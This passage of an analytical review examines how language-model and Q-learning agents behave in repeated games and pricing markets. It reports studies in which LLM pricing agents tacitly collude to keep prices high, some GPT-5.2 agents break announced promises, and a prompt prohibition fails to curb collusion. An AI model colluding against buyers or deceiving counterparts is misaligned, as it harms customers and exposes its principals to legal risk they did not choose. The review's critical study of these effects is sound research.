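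Finally, the researchers asked for moves without written reasoning, which generally made the decline smaller. With 80 rounds in view, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100 per cent of the time without reasoning and 7 per cent with it. That comparison comes from the game in which reasoning reduced the model's cooperation most, so the effect is usually smaller. A cooperation rate still needs a note on whether the model reasoned first.

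### Open models beside human players

Some researchers hope to use language models in place of human subjects, which requires the models to react to a set-up as people do. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared five small open models (versions of Falcon, Gemma, Llama 3.1, Phi and Qwen 2.5) with people from a 2022 experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues. The models played 100 rounds with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and, like the people, chose between "blue" and "yellow".

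| Player | Cooperation, fixed partner | Cooperation, changing partners | Total payoff, fixed | Total payoff, changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 56% | 29% | 212 | 157 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 300 | 300 |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% | 289 | 270 |
| Phi Mini | 28% | 50% | 177 | 248 |

People cooperated 56 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28 per cent when their partners changed. None of the models had a comparable drop, and Llama and Phi cooperated more when partners changed. With a fixed partner, Phi cooperated 28 per cent of the time, half the human rate, though Gao and Raffo describe the two rates as relatively close.

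The two "changing partners" conditions differ. The people changed partners, whereas the model was told that its opponent would change but played a single agent with no memory. The model's condition therefore changed the opponent as well as the information. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 3. If Phi's rates and payoffs refer to the same agent, this implies that its opponents cooperated about 35 per cent of the time in the fixed condition and 66 per cent in the changing one. Phi may have cooperated more because its opponent was more cooperative.

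The prompt also told each model that it was a human with limited ability to compute optimal strategies, so these aren't the models' rates under neutral instructions. Gao and Raffo describe each trial as 100 rounds and report no significance tests. If each rate comes from one match, the 22-point difference between Phi's two rates could be chance variation between matches. The human figures are averages over more than 90 people in each condition, who varied widely.

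### Separating the model from the set-up

The simplest method is to change one thing and keep the rest of the prompt the same, as in the test of decimal places, but the result may hold only for the starting prompt. For example, changing the instruction to "cooperative" raises Claude Haiku's cooperation by 18 points at a scale of 1 but lowers it by 23 points at a scale of 0.1. When researchers suspect that two factors interact, they need to test every combination.

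Researchers also need to know how much a rate varies when the same experiment is repeated. Huynh and colleagues reran four scales with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, using new matches. The rates differed from the first run by 0.2, 1.4, 0.2 and 3.8 points, far less than the model's 19-point range across scales. Longer matches can't replace these repeats, because rounds in the same match depend on each other.

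Because every model was tested in the same 50 set-ups, they can be compared within each set-up, which is more useful than comparing averages. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite averages 75 per cent cooperation and Claude Haiku 4.5 averages 42 per cent. Their ranges overlap, but Gemini cooperated more in all 50 set-ups, so the difference holds across the scales and languages tested. Gemini's average is also higher than Grok's 71 per cent, but each cooperated more than the other in 25 set-ups, so which is more cooperative depends on the set-up.

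A published rate should come with its range across set-ups and the number of set-ups tried, because the range widens as a study adds more. For Grok, a report should give "71 per cent on average, from 12 to 100 per cent in 50 set-ups" rather than just "71 per cent". Cost rarely justifies testing only one set-up. Huynh and colleagues spent less than $160 on their new study, and 2,000 matches with GPT-5.4 Nano cost $3.68.

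### Model versions

Two models from the same family can differ both in how often they cooperate and in how they respond to instructions. In identical set-ups, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite cooperated 62 per cent of the time on average, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 75 per cent. At a scale of 0.1, the instruction to be cooperative raised the first model's rate by 60 percentage points and lowered the second's by 58. Affonso's study also found that newer models cooperated less than older ones at one company and more at another, so there is no general trend to extrapolate.

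Providers can also replace the model behind an undated name, after which a study can't be repeated exactly. Four of the six model names in the payoff-scaling study include a date, the latest being March 2026. The models in the other studies here are older, and many are small. Their rates are no guide to models released since mid-2026, which have to be tested in their own matches, in several set-ups.

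## Who and what the payoffs leave out

A group's mean payoff covers only the players. That's enough in a laboratory game that affects nobody else, but many of the situations that repeated games represent also affect outsiders. In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, the prisoners cooperate by keeping silent, which may be bad for the victims of their crime. Shops that set prices every week may cooperate by keeping them high, which is bad for their customers.

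Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to make, and buyers want 10 − p units at a price of p. If the sellers undercut each other until the price reaches 0, they earn nothing. Buyers take 10 units, whose value to them falls from 10 for the first to close to 0 for the last, so they gain 10 × 10/2 = 50. If both sellers hold the price at 5, buyers take 5 units, so the sellers earn 25 between them and the buyers gain 5 × 5/2 = 12.5. Cooperating raises the sellers' combined payoff from 0 to 25 but lowers the total for sellers and buyers from 50 to 37.5.

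The same market can also produce an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Each seller chooses a price of 5 or 4. The cheaper seller serves all the buyers, and if the prices are equal, the sellers split the buyers between them.

| Prices | Sellers' profits | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 5 | 12.5 and 12.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| One 5, one 4 | 0 and 24 | 18 | 42 |
| Both 4 | 12 and 12 | 18 | 42 |

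For the sellers, T is 24, R is 12.5, P is 12 and S is 0, which meets both conditions for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both always charge 5, they have a cooperation rate of 100 per cent, a normalised payoff of 1 and perfect equality. Compared with mutual defection, the sellers gain 1 point between them and the buyers lose 5.5. Breaking the arrangement counts as betrayal by the usual measure, but it benefits the buyers. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes collusion as a scenario in which "cooperation itself is socially undesirable".

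### Learning algorithms that keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pairs of pricing algorithms compete in a simulated market. The algorithms used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation and updates one entry per round. They chose among 15 prices and could see only the previous round's prices. They couldn't communicate and weren't instructed to cooperate. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions, normally until neither strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

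They measured the result with a profit gain:

profit gain = (mean profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit).

Competitive profit is what each firm earns in the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and monopoly profit is what it earns when prices maximise the firms' joint profit. The formula has the same form as the normalised payoff. The gain was between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on the learning settings. In the settings the researchers examined most closely, it was 85 per cent with two firms, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four. A normalised payoff of 0.80 counted as a success in *CoopEval*, but a similar number here is a warning sign of harm to buyers.

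The harm to buyers can also be calculated, because the demand formula determines what they gain. If both firms charge p, and we scale the market to 100 potential sales, the buyers' gain is 25 × ln(2e^(8 − 4p) + 1). Moving from the competitive price of 1.47 to the monopoly price of 1.92 raises the firms' joint profit by about 23 and lowers the buyers' gain by about 39, so buyers lose roughly 1.7 for every 1 that the firms gain.

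Algorithms may charge high prices because they are colluding or because they haven't learned that a lower price would earn more. To test for collusion, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and in most cases prices returned to their old level after five to seven rounds. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the first algorithm lost more in later profits than it gained from the cut. These algorithms would rate highly as partners by the measures used for the prisoner's dilemma, because they cooperate, punish a defection and then forgive it.

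Researchers still dispute how far such results reflect coordination. As Lee (2026) recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Abada and Lambin (2023) and den Boer and colleagues (2022) showed that algorithms can end up with high prices because they explored too little. The dispute matters for antitrust law, which generally requires an agreement, but a given price costs buyers the same whether or not the sellers coordinated. *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (2026) treats welfare and collusion as separate questions. It reports that average welfare in its simulated market for AI services was below the competitive reference under the learned pricing policies, but that this doesn't prove strategic collusion.

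The algorithms also learned slowly. With mid-range settings, a session took about 850,000 rounds on average. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained algorithms new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent before recovering. Evidence from real markets is therefore important. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), in which margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

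### Language models as sellers

Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano's team had used. Each agent saw up to 100 past rounds and its own notes. It was instructed to maximise long-run profit, but wasn't given the demand formula or told that its competitor was a computer.

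The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs of 300 rounds for each. The first included an instruction not to take actions that "undermine profitability", and the second included a reminder that a seller who charges less than the competitor usually sells more. Prices rose above the competitive level with both prompts, and profits came close to those of a monopolist with the first. Sellers given the second prompt charged 1.69 on average and earned 28.6 each, a profit gain of 55 per cent. Telling agents that early profit was preferable to late profit should weaken collusion, but the average price remained 1.69.

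The agents often wrote in their notes that they wanted to avoid a price war. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is better evidence than the notes alone that concern about price wars raised prices.

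A repeat of the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026 gave an average price of 1.79 and an average profit of 27.19 per seller, compared with a profit of 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly. Profit had risen 43 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and price 71 per cent. The paper describes both as about halfway, which is roughly right for profit but too low for price. Profit can rise by a smaller share of that distance than price when sellers charge different amounts or exceed the monopoly price, so a profit index can understate the effect on buyers.

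Fish and colleagues also tested auctions with two bidders who both valued the item at v. In equilibrium, both bid v and earn nothing. Agents earned 0.115v on average when their prompt stressed the advantage of low bids, and 0.006v when it stressed the advantage of high bids. One of the bidders always gets an item worth v, so whatever the bidders earn comes out of the revenue of the auctioneer, who is not one of the players. Unlike the price of 5 in the first example, these low bids don't reduce the total.

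### Prices above the monopoly level

Lee extended the experiment to four sellers and four language models, using the cheapest model from each provider and setting it to reason as little as possible. The models played 20 runs of 200 rounds in each combination. When all four sellers used the same model, the profit gain was 79 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 24 per cent for DeepSeek's model and zero for GPT-5 Nano.

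GPT-5 Nano's prices drifted above the monopoly level instead of being driven down by competition. Above that level, so many buyers leave that the sellers' profits fall too. A profit index can't distinguish this from competition because, at a high enough price, profits fall back to their competitive level. The first two prices in the table are from Lee, the third is the price at which this happens, and the buyers' gains are calculated from the demand formula.

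| Price charged by all four | Sellers' joint profit | Buyers' gain | Total | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 (competition) | 0.33 | 1.02 | 1.35 | 0% |
| 2.05 (monopoly) | 0.80 | 0.36 | 1.16 | 100% |
| 2.71 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0% |

The first and last rows have the same profit gain, but buyers in the last row have lost 95 per cent of what competition would give them. Lee reports a price index alongside the profit index for this reason.

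In Lee's market, GPT-5 Nano did not benefit buyers by undercutting other sellers, even though it had cooperated in only 1.5 per cent of choices in Affonso's games. The prompts and reasoning settings differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that a cooperation rate from one game may reveal little about effects on outsiders in another.

In mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest price and settled highest, but DeepSeek and Claude priced slightly below it and earned more. Payoffs are therefore a poor guide to which agent caused the harm by raising prices. Among the mixed markets, only those with one seller of each model had a significantly lower profit gain than the average single-model market, so mixing models didn't generally reduce collusion.

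*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports more reassuring results for larger markets. Two language models instructed to be patient priced about 22 per cent above the competitive equilibrium and three priced 36 per cent above it, but four priced only 11 per cent above it and five only 3 per cent. Collusion broke down when a language model faced a Q-learning algorithm. In Lee's market, a price 11 per cent above the equilibrium would mean a profit gain of about 29 per cent, far below what Claude and Gemini reached. The extent of collusion therefore depends on the model and the market as well as the number of sellers.

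Models can also collude through quantities. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models selling several products divided the market between them. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), GPT-4 firms produced less than in equilibrium, which kept prices 12 to 32 per cent higher. The paper calls this "collectively beneficial, though not equally so", but it counts only the benefit to the firms, not the effect on buyers.

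Algorithms that raise sellers' profits don't always hurt buyers. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) simulated sellers that used Q-learning in a market where buyers have to search for products. When search costs were high, the algorithms settled on lower prices than full competition would produce, and both sellers and buyers could be better off. Sellers also compete through advertising, so they can probably gain by spending less on it. A high joint payoff for the players is therefore not by itself evidence of harm, and researchers have to measure buyers' welfare separately.

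### Adding up different people's payoffs

Including outsiders raises a further problem, because adding a buyer's gain to a seller's profit assumes that a unit is worth the same to both. The problem already exists with two players. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, ten rounds in which B exploits A give a combined payoff of 50, and ten rounds of mutual cooperation give 60. If B's payoffs are multiplied by 10 and every move stays the same, the totals become 500 and 330, so exploitation scores higher than cooperation.

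| Match | Original totals (A, B) | Sum | Product | Sum after rescaling B | Product after rescaling B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 0, 50 | 50 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Mutual cooperation | 30, 30 | 60 | 900 | 330 | 9,000 |

Exploitation now has a higher sum of payoffs than mutual cooperation, though no choice has changed and B still prefers the same outcomes. Ranking the outcomes by the product of payoffs gives the same order as before, because multiplying B's payoffs by 10 multiplies every product by 10.

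Normalising each player's payoff separately also removes the effect of the units. Whatever the scale, B's normalised payoff is 2 in the exploitation match and 1 under mutual cooperation, so the pair's average is 0.75 in the first case and 1 in the second. But this average counts the step from mutual defection to mutual cooperation as equally valuable to both players, even if it means a meal to one and almost nothing to the other.

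The economist John Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, separates two kinds of comparison. Adding utilities requires comparing differences, such as whether B gains more by moving from 3 to 5 than A loses by moving from 3 to 0. It doesn't matter where each person's scale starts. The maximin rule requires comparing levels, because it depends on who is worse off. For example, it ranks totals of 20 and 20 above totals of 25 and 15, but if we multiply the second player's points by 10, the lower total in each pair becomes 20 and 25 respectively, and the ranking reverses.

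Many economists have doubted that either comparison means anything, because nobody has direct access to another person's mind. Harsanyi's 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, opens by acknowledging that the simple idea of welfare as a sum had not survived such criticism. In the later article, he answers that we make these comparisons all the time, as when we give a spare concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most. He supposes that a person's utility depends on their circumstances and psychological characteristics, through laws that are the same for everybody. We don't know those laws well, so we will make mistakes, particularly about people whose background differs from ours, but a mistaken judgement can still be meaningful. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng also defends such comparisons in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal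 Utility Comparisons*, using the idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness.

Harsanyi's argument is about people with a common psychology, so it is little help in comparing the points that two language models earn, unless those points stand for something that people receive.

A rough comparison of the players' points is often enough. The economist Amartya Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, objected that the literature had considered only two extremes, full comparability and none. Suppose one of B's original points is worth w of A's. Exploitation then totals 50w and mutual cooperation totals 30 + 30w, so mutual cooperation is better whenever w is below 1.5. An observer who is sure only that w lies between 0.5 and 1.4 can still rank the two matches, but one who thinks it could also be 2 can't. Mutual cooperation is better for these players than mutual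 defection whatever the value of w, because both of them gain.

How we judge the two sellers in the first example also depends on a weight. If 1 unit of money to the sellers counts as much as w units to the buyers, a price of 0 gives a total of 50 and a price of 5 gives 12.5 + 25w. Competition is better unless w exceeds 1.5. It might if the sellers were poor farmers and the buyers a rich company, but we can't tell that from the record of prices and profits.

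### Agents that act for someone else

Some agents act for a person, called the principal, as a pricing agent does for a merchant or a shopping agent does for a customer. The points in a test of such an agent are meant to represent what the principal wants, but they can fail to do so in several ways.

The principal may have aims that the score omits. Fish and colleagues describe merchants who don't want to collude, ask a chatbot whether it would lead them to, and are assured it won't. If several of them then let language models set their prices, the prices may still be collusive, even though every merchant acted in good faith. The score includes the extra profit but not the merchant's wish to stay within the law or the risk of an investigation. Fish and colleagues also quote a senior US Justice Department official, who warned in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

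Adding the missing aim to the instructions may not be enough. Lee cites Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), who found that an external enforcement mechanism reduced collusion in a market of language models, but a prohibition in the prompt did not.

Scores also tend to leave out the time and money an interaction takes. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, chatting with the AI before every round instead of once per match hardly raised cooperation, and the payoffs didn't account for the extra time it took. Computing costs are usually missing as well. The output for one pricing decision cost about 0.056 cents with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.003 cents with GPT-5 Nano, at the list prices and average output lengths that Lee gives. That hardly matters to a shop that changes one price a day, but a retailer using Claude Haiku 4.5 to reprice 1,000 products every minute would pay about $800 a day for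 the output alone.

Payoffs can also leave out deception. In the diner's dilemma of Shi and colleagues, groups of GPT-5.2 agents broke their word far more often than groups of Claude agents, yet both earned the same. A principal who needs suppliers to believe future promises would prefer the Claude agents. However, penalizing every broken announcement would be too crude, because the Llama agents' broken announcements mostly helped the others.

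An agent may also serve its principal badly because other agents have learned to exploit it. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso on "vertical tacit collusion", in which online platforms and sellers independently learn, with no explicit agreement, to exploit biases in shopping agents. Customers lose, but this would look like successful coordination in a test that measured only the joint payoff of platforms and sellers.

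### Why a simple game may still be the right one

Experimenters can reply that they leave these things out on purpose. A real market has changing costs, new competitors, loyal customers and lawyers, and any of them could explain a high price. A simple game has only one conflict, between a higher payoff now and a higher total over the whole match, and it lets the researcher change one condition at a time.

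Calvano and colleagues tested whether punishment keeps prices high, which would be very hard to establish in a real market. If it does, prices should fall when punishment is impossible or when future profit carries little weight. Algorithms with no memory of past prices made only modest profit gains. As the researchers reduced the weight on future profit, the gain fell from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent, and up to 12 per cent could come from rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available one alone. The gain rose slightly at still lower weights, which the researchers attribute to a side effect on learning.

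The reply holds for conclusions that don't require a view about outsiders. These include conclusions about how the players behave, such as that these algorithms set higher prices when they have memory and give weight to future payoffs, or that a change of prompt makes GPT-4 charge more. They also include the conclusion that both players do better under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection, provided that their points measure something they or their principals want.

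Finding that agents cooperate more doesn't show that people will be better off if we use them. The market with prices of 5 and 4 has the same structure for its players as a game about sharing a well, but an agent that follows the same cooperative rule in both will help the neighbours who share the well and overcharge the customers in the market. To tell which game a test resembles, researchers have to identify the people who are affected but aren't players, and estimate their gains and losses. In a pricing experiment with a known demand formula, they can calculate the effect on customers and add it to the results table as one more column.
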